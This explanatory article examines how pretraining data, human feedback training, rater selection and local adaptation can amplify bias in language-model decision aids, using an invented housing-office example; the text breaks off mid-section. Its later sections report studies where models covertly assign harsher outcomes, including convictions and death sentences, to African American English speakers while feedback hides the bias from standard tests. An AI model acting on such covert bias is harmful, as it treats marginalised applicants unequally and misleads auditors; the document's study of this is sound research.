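# How local knowledge and human feedback can amplify bias in language-model decision systems

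## How a language model becomes a decision aid, and where bias can grow

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Employers, hospitals and public agencies use such models for decision support, in which software scores, ranks, summarises or recommends and a person or organisation decides. A general model rarely suits that work without adaptation. Its developer trains it on human judgements of its answers, and the organisation that buys it then fits it to local conditions, for example by training it further on the organisation's own records or giving it documents to read. Human feedback and local knowledge usually make a model more useful. They can also carry unequal treatment of marginalised groups (people with less access to resources, power or fair treatment because of a shared characteristic or circumstance) into its recommendations,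 and sometimes make that treatment more unequal.

In an invented example, a city housing office has far more applicants than flats. A caseworker interviews each applicant and types up a note. A language model reads the note, marks the case "urgent" or "standard", and adds a two-sentence explanation. The caseworker then decides who goes on the shortlist. Real agencies already do something similar without a language model. *Street-Level AI* (2025) describes the VI-SPDAT, a set of short questionnaires that homelessness services use to set priorities, covering topics such as housing history, health and social support. Santa Clara County in California and parts of Canada still used it in 2024, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025).

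### Bias, harm and amplification

Bias here means a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a system treats or describes groups. A system is biased if it marks two otherwise identical notes differently because one carries a name common among Black Americans. Disabled applicants will also get "urgent" more often if the office's rules give weight to ill health, but the task justifies that difference. Deciding which differences are justified is hard, and researchers have often skipped this step. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained which system behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why.

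The same survey distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the unequal distribution of something of value, such as a flat, a job interview or a loan. Representational harm is a demeaning, stereotyped or missing portrayal of a group. A summary that calls one applicant "determined" and another "aggressive" for the same conduct is representational harm, even if both get a flat. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) also observes that researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities that generated text produces. Much of the evidence on language models therefore concerns stereotypes in text, and a stereotype score may not predict which applicants get housing.

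The standard way to check for this kind of bias is a paired test, which changes only a group cue and compares the outputs. The housing office could take 500 old notes, make two copies of each, put a name common among white Americans on one copy and a name common among Black Americans on the other, and count how many in each set the model labels "urgent". Because the copies are otherwise identical, differences in need cannot explain a difference between the two counts. The test covers only the cue it changes, so a model that treats both sets of names alike may still respond differently to a neighbourhood, a school or a way of writing.

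Bias amplification is an increase in such a gap from before a step to after it:

amplification = gap after the step − gap before the step

Suppose the model marks 60% of notes urgent under the white-associated names and 50% under the Black-associated names, a gap of 10 percentage points. After further training, it marks 80% and 62% urgent. The gap is now 18 points, so amplification is 18 − 10 = 8 points, even though the model now marks more notes urgent in both sets. We can measure amplification between a system's training data and its outputs the same way, by subtracting the gap in the data from the gap in the outputs.

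The input-to-output version is older and comes from research on images. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a collection of photographs in which women made up 66% of the people cooking. A model trained on the collection labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time, an amplification of 18 percentage points.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that an amplification of zero means the model is exactly as biased as its data. A negative value means only that the model reduced the gap. Subtracting the data's gap from the model's can mislead when the gap changes direction. If a 10-point advantage for one group becomes a 15-point advantage for the other, the result is −25, which looks like a large improvement even though the inequality has grown and now disadvantages the group that was ahead. It is safer to report both gaps along with the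 difference.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found further problems with the original image measure. In one dataset, ovens were disproportionately associated with women, but men outnumbered women by about two and a half to one and so appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens. The trained model strengthened the link between women and ovens, yet the measure recorded a reduction in bias. They also cut the overall amplification score from 0.040 to 0.001 just by moving the cut-off at which the model labelled a person a man. The housing office, too, uses a cut-off to decide which cases count as urgent, and a gap at one cut-off may shrink or vanish at another. Wang and Russakovsky add that the measure treats the patterns in the data as correct, which makes it a poor guide to whether an allocation is fair. If past caseworkers underserved a group, a model that matches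 their record perfectly has zero amplification but still underserves that group.

A training or adaptation step can reproduce a gap, so that 10 points before remain 10 points after. It can also enlarge a gap, as in the example above, or introduce one where the earlier model had none. Finally, it can hide a gap, so that the test with names shows no gap while notes that signal the same group through a neighbourhood still get lower priority. The usual test cannot distinguish a hidden gap from one that has been removed. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, warns that without rigorous evaluation a team cannot tell whether a fix reduced bias or moved it somewhere less visible.

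### From web text to an assistant

The housing model starts with pretraining. A developer adjusts an untrained network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The housing office has no part in this, but the model it uses has learned the associations in that text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the open text collection used to train a model called OLMo, for 220 occupations. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

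Such associations form early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of several open models on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and recorded how often the model found the stereotyped sentence more probable. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this score rose most sharply within roughly the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time the model acquired basic language ability. They attribute this to the network learning stereotypes as it does any other frequent pattern of words. Cleaning the training text is difficult because removing a source can have mixed effects. Leaving out Reddit posts brought gender scores closer to even on both of their benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two.

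A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Several further stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides them into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Housing priority has no correct answer that a computer can check, so the first two stages are most relevant to the example.

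In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of example requests paired with good answers. For the housing model, these might include case notes with well-written summaries. If every applicant in the examples has a lease, a payslip and a phone number, the model isn't trained to recognise urgent need in someone who sleeps on a cousin's sofa.

In preference tuning, people called raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and their choices become training data. Much of the method's appeal is that choosing between two summaries is easier than writing a good one. But the data also reflects the raters' ideas of what makes an answer sensible, polite or credible.

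### How comparisons become scores, and scores become behaviour

To train on comparisons, developers need to turn them into numbers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual method, which relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Here x is the request, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that request, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. P is the probability that a rater picks A, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. P is 50% if the scores are equal, 62% if A scores half a point higher, and 73% if A scores one point higher. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to assign scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each answer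 gets a single score, which averages the preferences of raters who disagree.

The language model then trains against those scores. Chasing the score alone would push it towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the version from which preference tuning started. The goal is to make this quantity as large as possible:

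average of r(x, y) − β × D(p, p₀)

Here, y is an answer the model generates, p is the model in training, and p₀ is the reference model. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p's probabilities for answers have drifted from p₀'s and is zero when the two agree. Beta (β) is a positive number that sets how heavily training penalizes this drift. A large beta keeps the model close to where it began, while a small one lets the scores outweigh the penalty.

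This problem has an exact ideal solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of answer y to request x is the old probability multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Preference tuning therefore reweights the answers the reference model would already produce. If raters have no preference between two answers, the odds between them don't change.

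The effect of this on the gap between groups depends on the raters. Suppose the housing model has only two possible answers, "urgent" and "standard", beta is 0.5, and training reaches the ideal solution. Each cell of the table below lists the figure for notes with white-associated names, then the figure for the same notes with Black-associated names.

| Raters' behaviour | "Urgent" before tuning | Raters who prefer "urgent" | "Urgent" after tuning | Amplification |
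|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 60% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 60% / 50% | 0 points |
| Same lean for both | 60% / 50% | 62% / 62% | 80% / 73% | −3 points |
| Weaker lean for Black-associated names | 60% / 50% | 62% / 56% | 80% / 62% | +8 points |
| Weaker lean, model even at the start | 50% / 50% | 62% / 56% | 73% / 62% | +11 points |

In the bottom row, a 6-point difference among the raters becomes an 11-point difference in a model that started with none. The exponential causes this increase, and beta controls how strong it is. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and real models have many more than two possible answers, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and can't be used to predict how an actual product will behave. They do show that feedback has no fixed effect on bias, since the same procedure can leave a gap unchanged, shrink it or widen it.

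Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the ideal solution for the reward, which equals beta times the logarithm of p(y | x) / p₀(y | x), plus a term that depends only on the request. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same request, so that term cancels. The resulting formula for the raters' choices contains only the model in training and the reference model. The developer can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model still as the anchor.

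A comparison dataset can unintentionally favour one group. In the one that OLMo's developers used for DPO, Thaler and colleagues found that male words outnumbered female words by 12.8% in the accepted answers and by 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training towards the accepted answers may therefore have pushed the model to write about women more often. The researchers offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it by retraining.

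### Local records, documents and the caseworker

The housing office now has a capable assistant with no knowledge of the city. Knowledge adaptation means fitting a general model to a place, organisation or user. It can be done in two technically different ways.

Fine-tuning on the office's records changes the model's weights, and every later answer comes from the changed model. The office might train it on ten years of notes paired with the priority each case received. The model would then learn how caseworkers decided, which may differ from what applicants needed. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, a study of policymakers in Los Angeles, lists messy data, bias from human decisions and high staff turnover among the widespread problems in homelessness services. A record of "no response to follow-up" could mean that the applicant lost interest, or that the caseworker left and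 nobody called the applicant.

Retrieval, stored memory and written instructions change the model's input but not its weights. With retrieval, software finds documents relevant to the case, such as the eligibility rules or the applicant's earlier file, and adds them to the input along with the new note. Memory adds saved details from earlier sessions, and instructions are standing text that the office writes once. A prejudiced remark in an old file can also affect the recommendation this way, but an auditor can delete the remark, run the case again and see what changes. Removing a single record's influence from the weights is harder, because the office would need a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning or would have to train it again without the record.

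The recommendation then goes to a caseworker. *Street-Level AI* cites evidence from homelessness services that even fairly simple risk scores subtly and systematically shift the judgements of frontline staff. The caseworker also has information that the model lacks, and works differently. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare, found that language models on their own do not reproduce the back-and-forth, rule-bound way caseworkers reach decisions under uncertainty. A caseworker might therefore correct a biased recommendation, accept it, or override recommendations more readily for some applicants than for others. As before, subtracting the gap in recommendations from the gap in final decisions gives the human contribution. The final decision goes into the records, so if the office fine-tunes again next year, the model will train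 partly on choices it helped to make. *AI Insights* lists this feedback loop among the risks.

### Finding the step responsible

Testing only the finished system does not show which step caused a gap in its results. If the housing model favours some names over others, the cause could be the web text, the example answers, the raters, the office's records, a retrieved file, or several of these together. To find out whether one step is responsible, someone has to run the same test before and after that step and keep everything else the same. That comparison does not determine whether the gap breaks the law.

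Studies of this design are still few, and their results do not fully agree. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores stayed broadly stable through post-training, although occupational stereotypes strengthened by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and weakened by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Racial stereotypes weakened slightly in all three model families they compared. When they copied internal signals from a pretrained model into its post-trained version, the signals had nearly the same effect there, which suggests that post-training had left the underlying mechanisms in place. They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of benchmarks and models of at most 13 billion parameters. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, also traced most of the effect to pretraining, but they studied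 cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists describe in people, rather than unequal treatment of groups.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found much larger changes in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write short life stories of workers in 15 occupations without giving the worker's gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after the final stage. Post-training shifted the stories towards women but still reproduced the occupational stereotype, with carpenters and mechanics remaining the least likely to be women. Inspecting the fine-tuning data would not have predicted this shift, because female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and mentions of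 the 15 occupations leaned male.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. Sentence probabilities and the characters in a story are different outputs, neither of them a housing decision, and a training stage can change one while barely changing the other. Some of the change measured between pretrained and later versions may also come from the wording of the prompts. A pretrained model cannot follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story to continue and gave the later versions a request. Thaler and colleagues did much the same.

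Chance could also explain a wider gap. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Overall stereotype scores on one benchmark varied by about 4 points between the models, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19. A housing office that fine-tunes once and sees a gap widen by 8 points cannot yet conclude that its records caused the change. It would need to repeat the fine-tuning several times with different random seeds, run the same 500 paired notes through each fine-tuned model and the original, and check that the gap widens consistently.

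## Raters who disagree: how one reward model treats minority preferences

The housing office's model also drafts letters to applicants. Suppose each letter can end by asking the applicant to phone the office (answer A) or by offering to arrange everything by text message (answer B). The developer shows both endings to a pool of raters who are not prejudiced and who all choose reasonably. Seventy per cent prefer A because a call is quicker. The other 30% prefer B, many because they are hard of hearing or often run out of phone credit.

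The reward model has to turn this split into one score for each ending. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% share for A means that A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the reference model used the two endings equally often and training reaches the ideal solution, the tuned model picks A 70% of the time with beta at 1, just as the raters did. It picks A about 84% of the time with beta at 0.5 and about 99.98% of the time with beta at 0.1. At that last setting, about two letters in every 10,000 offer a text message.

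The tuned model's odds are the raters' odds, 7 to 3, raised to the power of 1/beta, so they are squared at a beta of 0.5 and raised to the tenth power at 0.1. A letter that ends in B earns 0.85 points less reward, and B stays in use only because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If preferences followed group lines exactly, the gap between the two groups' chances of getting the ending they prefer would grow from zero before tuning to 40 percentage points at a beta of 1 and almost 100 at 0.1.

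This result assumes that a single reward represents all the raters, that the reward model reproduces their split perfectly, and that optimisation is ideal. It also depends on how often the reference model picked A before tuning. If that had been only 20% of the time, tuning at a beta of 0.5 would have brought A to 58%. A beta of 1 does not guarantee balance either, because software that always outputs the most probable ending would still send A to everyone.

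The single score also leaves out how much each answer matters to people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Feedback training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need it. As an invented example, suppose dropping the subject gains 80% of students 1 point each and loses the other 20% 10 points each. The average student loses 1.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons favour dropping it.

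Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. With only two answers, this is a majority vote. As with voters in an election, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Evidence from training and from opinion polls

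Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a more general result about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference tuning with a reward model). They first show that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the raters. They then define a group's alignment gap as the reward it loses, by its own standard, when the developer tunes one model for everyone instead of one for that group. This gap has a minimum size:

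alignment gap ≥ c × ε × (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's, and c combines constants that depend on the model. Halving β quadruples the minimum loss. Raising a group's share from 10% to 20% barely changes it, since 1 − η falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The actual loss could be much larger than this minimum.

They also trained reward models on mixtures of two groups of raters. GPT-4 simulated the raters using written descriptions of what each group liked. Accuracy in the table is how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the group preferred.

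| Majority raters for each minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At two to one, the reward model was already slightly less accurate for the minority than guessing, which would score 50%. An overall average can hide the minority's low accuracy. A developer who tested the last model on raters mixed ten to one would see about 69% accuracy, almost the same as with the balanced mixture. Simulated raters follow their instructions more consistently than people do, so real groups would probably separate less cleanly.

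The best-known evidence from real products comes from models that have long since been superseded. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability a model gave to each option with the share of Americans who chose it, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. Every group's opinions were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, while the models without that training were closest to moderate, lower-income people. However, AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the untuned ones. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, but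 the models still matched some groups better than others.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the much stronger claim that models trained with RLHF give more than 99% probability to majority opinions. They cite no source, but the figure matches a narrower finding by Santurkar and colleagues that one model, text-davinci-003, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views among liberals and moderates, which need not be the views of most Americans. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of 99%. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) also describes a model that put high probability on one answer to some questions on which people across countries disagreed. A small beta would produce this kind of concentration, but comparing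 a model's answers with polls can't show that it was the cause.

### Who the raters are

The fullest descriptions of raters date from 2022. According to Santurkar and colleagues, the raters who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. The models matched the opinions of people 65 or older poorly, among the worst of any group. Models without any feedback training also matched older people poorly, so the rater pool may not be the cause.

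Companies also differed in how they chose raters. OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, as Coyne (2026) recounts in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Anthropic did not filter by agreement and mainly looked for people who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations. Developers disclose little about their current practice.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review research which found that raters' identities and beliefs influence what they label as toxic, and that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's stated views. They propose that a rater's state at the time also affects the labels. For example, someone who has spent weeks labelling distressing material might start to favour answers that offer comfort quickly. Random shifts of this kind would average out over many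 raters, but they wouldn't if working conditions pushed everyone the same way. Suppose 1,000 raters would choose A 50% of the time when rested and 55% when exhausted. If all of them are exhausted, hiring another 1,000 under the same conditions makes the estimate more precise but leaves it near 55%. Similarly, if most raters mark down a dialect such as African American English, adding similar raters won't remove the bias. So far the effect of rater state is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers.

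### What a broader pool can and can't fix

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to collect feedback from a wider range of people. The participants included samples matched to the UK and US censuses. Each participant completed a survey, then had several conversations with language models, some of them about values or controversial subjects. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike a choice between two answers, the slider records how strong a preference is, and every rating is linked to that participant's profile.

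One experiment let some participants choose a model on behalf of everyone else. It used many panels of 100 people, some drawn from the whole US sample and others only from its white participants. Each panel's choice was the model its members rated highest on average. The experiment then measured how well that model suited the whole sample and particular groups within it. The all-white panels tended to choose models that suited the population better on average but left non-white participants worse off. A developer looking only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels. The experiment involved no training, so it shows that the choice of raters can disadvantage a group, but not whether tuning would enlarge the disadvantage.

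No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. Participants chose the most popular model in the US sample only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others picked at random.

The survey also asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common value and appeared in 49% of them, while no other value appeared in as many as 25%. Participants who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear every side and judge for themselves, and some wanted facts that they thought other people found too unpopular to say. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Many preferences were conditional,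 such as accepting a behaviour only if the user asks for it, and a rater who can only choose between two answers cannot record that condition.

These replies were brief and unprompted, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people coding the same replies agreed only moderately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that RLHF lets the majority absorb minority preferences, but they did not train a model to test this. Their study does establish that raters disagree, often about something other than quality, and a single score would have to average those disagreements. They also checked 50 of the conversations for errors and found two in which the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes, so raters can train a model away from something they say they want.

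A more representative pool of raters would correct some of these problems, but it would not change how training treats minority preferences. If the office's original raters had all been people who like phone calls, a census-matched pool would reveal that 30% of the public prefers a text. But that is the same 70/30 split as in the example, and tuning at a beta of 0.1 would still almost eliminate answer B.

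### Three roles for raters

Whether the pool should be representative also depends on why the developer consults raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may provide evidence about something the designers do not know. Or they may have authority, in which case their choice counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

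OpenAI's researchers openly gave the InstructGPT raters the first role, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". On this view, the rater pool can differ from the public, and it makes sense to turn away people who disagree with the designers. A rater for the housing office would choose the letter its managers would have sent, and the managers would remain fully responsible for the result.

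When raters provide evidence, the right pool depends on the question. To learn what the community thinks of the two letters, the office needs a pool that mirrors the community, and it should keep the 70% figure instead of recording only that A won. If the office wants to know whether a letter will exclude someone, a wide range of experience among the raters matters more than correct proportions. One deaf rater may immediately notice a problem that 99 hearing raters missed, and outvoting that rater would discard the most useful answer. Coyne connects this to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation are often best placed to recognise how a decision will harm them.

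Raters with the authority to decide resemble a small, unelected legislature. Their claim to that authority rests on being selected randomly or representatively and on the designers agreeing to follow their decisions. Screening raters for agreement with the designers would defeat the purpose of giving them authority. A small group may also deserve more influence than its numbers would give it, just as some legislatures guarantee seats to minorities.

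Coyne finds that developers often mix these roles without saying so. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify whose standard to use. A company could also advertise its model as reflecting the public's judgement while its own staff kept control, and so appear to have given up responsibility that it still holds. Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into parts and choosing a role for each. The housing office might ask benefits advisers whether a letter states the rules correctly, and a panel of residents which tone they prefer.

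### Training that keeps the disagreement

Chakraborty and colleagues propose giving each group its own reward model. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. The method assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, so no one has to state their race, age or disability. Each reward model then trains on its group's comparisons, and these two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

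The developer then tunes the language model in rounds. In each round, the developer calculates the average reward that every group receives from the current model and updates the model to raise the reward of the lowest group, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. This is called a max-min rule because it maximises the minimum average reward across groups.

With two simulated groups, the sorting step placed every rater correctly by the fourth round. GPT-4 then compared the tuned models with the original one on 50 prompts, using each group's standard. After ordinary tuning with ten majority raters for each minority rater, the model won 45 to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standard across three pairs of groups. The max-min version won 56 to 60%. By the majority's standard, the two methods were close, at 54 to 56% for ordinary tuning and 55 to 58% for max-min. One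 changed verdict would move a result by two points, but the minority did better under max-min in all three pairs.

The majority will not always lose so little. In an earlier test with the small model GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A review can be both, but the two letter endings cannot be combined. If both groups feel equally strongly, the max-min rule makes the model use each ending half the time, regardless of group size. This closes the gap between the groups, but the share of people who get their preferred ending falls from about 70% under ordinary tuning (at a beta of 0.1) to 50%.

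The worst-off group is also hard to identify. Because only differences between scores matter in Bradley-Terry, adding 5 points to every score in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged but make the group look better off. The method therefore has to put the groups on a common scale, and the choice of scale partly determines whom it helps. The worst-off group is also not necessarily a marginalised one, because the method sorts people by taste. It could be people who like bullet points, or people who want the model to repeat racist claims. In one of the replies that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, the respondent asked for "supposed 'hate speech'" to be allowed.

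Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it estimate a distribution for each answer, which is a range of possible scores with a probability for each, instead of a single score. The model trains on the same comparisons as before, with no information about who made them. The developer then checks how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers and how much from the spread within each answer's own range. A wide spread is a sign that raters disagreed for reasons the data does not record. The developer can then choose answers cautiously, marking down those that some raters would probably score very low.

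They tested this on a real dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether an answer avoided harm. The reward model's training data did not label which aim each rater had used, yet its distributions widened where the two aims conflicted. Cautious scoring also greatly reduced how often it favoured answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This is good evidence that the method can detect hidden disagreement, but the disagreement was between two sets of instructions, not between social groups. For the letters, cautious scoring would lower the scores of both endings, since each suits some people badly. It would favour a third ending that offers both a call and a text, if the language model ever writes one. It could equally favour a vague ending that everyone finds acceptable but useless.

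Both methods need enough data from the smaller group. In a pool of 100 raters, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has about 10 members. If 70% of that group prefers B, a random sample of 10 will lack a majority for B about one time in seven. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings of models were noisy even with 100 people. The problem is worse for transgender and non-binary people, who may number one or two in such a pool. A developer can pay to recruit extra raters from small groups, but Sahoo and colleagues argue that the resources needed to represent everyone while resisting manipulation eventually become unmanageable. They acknowledge that their estimates rest on worst cases and that current systems could improve a great deal before reaching that limit.

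Recruiting more raters from a group would not make its members agree. When PRISM participants from different backgrounds asked nearly the same question, they still disagreed about the answers, and background only partly predicted what they wanted to talk about. A reward model for "disabled applicants" would average the preferences of deaf people who want a text and blind people who would rather have a call, which is the same problem as using a single model for all applicants. Grouping raters by their choices avoids this mistake, but the developer then no longer knows which social groups the reward models represent.

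For letters, the office can ask applicants how they want to be contacted and give the model that information. Housing priority is harder, because there are fewer flats than applicants and marking one case urgent moves another down the list. Even with a separate reward model for every group, the office would have to decide how much weight to give each group's idea of urgency.

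## Race that is implied but not named: what feedback training leaves in place

Suppose the housing office lets applicants type their own statements into an online form. No statement mentions race, but some are written in African American English, the variety of English associated with Black communities in the United States. The raters who trained the model would have marked down an answer that insulted Black applicants. But they couldn't have caught a habit of giving one dialect lower priority, because raters compare answers to one request at a time and this habit shows only across different requests. The habit is an example of covert bias, in which a model rejects openly prejudiced statements but still treats people unequally because of an indirect cue such as dialect.

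### The dialect experiment

The best-known demonstration appeared in *Nature* and used models that are now obsolete. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. Their version, matched guise probing, uses text. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They placed each version in an unfinished sentence about what a person who says this tends to be, and recorded how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. Each adjective then gets a score:

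association = average of log(P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English))

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Because the two versions have the same meaning, this is a paired test of dialect. Real applicants who differ in dialect also tend to write about different things, so Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with unmatched tweets and got broadly the same results.

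Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took adjectives from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to pick words describing ethnic groups. The adjectives the models associated with African American English were closest to those respondents chose for African Americans in 1933. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the strongest associations for three of the models. When questions named Black people directly, the models produced much more favourable adjectives, closest to the survey answers from 2012. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general dislike of dialects or non-standard spelling could not explain the pattern.

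The same method can elicit decisions from the models. When they matched speakers to occupations, the jobs they linked least with African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly required a degree. The jobs they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. Occupations with a stronger link to the dialect tended to have lower prestige, although the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

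Two further experiments simulated trials in which the defendant's only statement was one of the tweets. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime. Leaving out all real evidence isolates the effect of dialect, but it also means the gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points can't predict what would happen with a full case file.

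### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues tested how feedback training affects this bias by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor, GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the five strongest adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

| Stereotypes | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Open: the prompt names Black people | +0.22 | +1.05 |
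| Covert: the prompt contains African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between open and covert stereotypes grew from 1.37 to 2.08 points, almost entirely because the open ones improved. The small change in the covert row could easily be chance, as could the rise from 0.153 to 0.187 in a separate measure of how strongly the models covertly held the 1933 stereotypes. The comparison supports the conclusion that feedback hid the bias from the usual tests without removing it. It doesn't establish the stronger claim in Hofmann and colleagues' discussion, that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice. With nine prompts per model, the comparison could also have missed a modest change in either direction, and it depends on feedback being the only difference that matters between two commercial products.

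Larger models handled African American English better and showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues think this prejudice comes from web text, which includes writing that mocks the dialect, and that developers' filters and feedback remove mainly the racism people recognise. Common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and standard American English equally. Filtering may even increase the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes evidence that quality filters disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models can also score the dialect lower, which would add to the bias during preference tuning.

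### An experiment in which alignment increased an association

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. This comparison is cleaner because the base and aligned versions share the same pretraining. The study's 9,232 prompts are of two kinds. An explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees that, for example, black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". An implicit prompt lists the two objects and tells the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Other prompts replace the objects with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or with words for guilt and innocence.

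An unbiased model would agree with about 0% of the explicit statements. On the implicit task, it would pair "black" with the negative word about 50% of the time.

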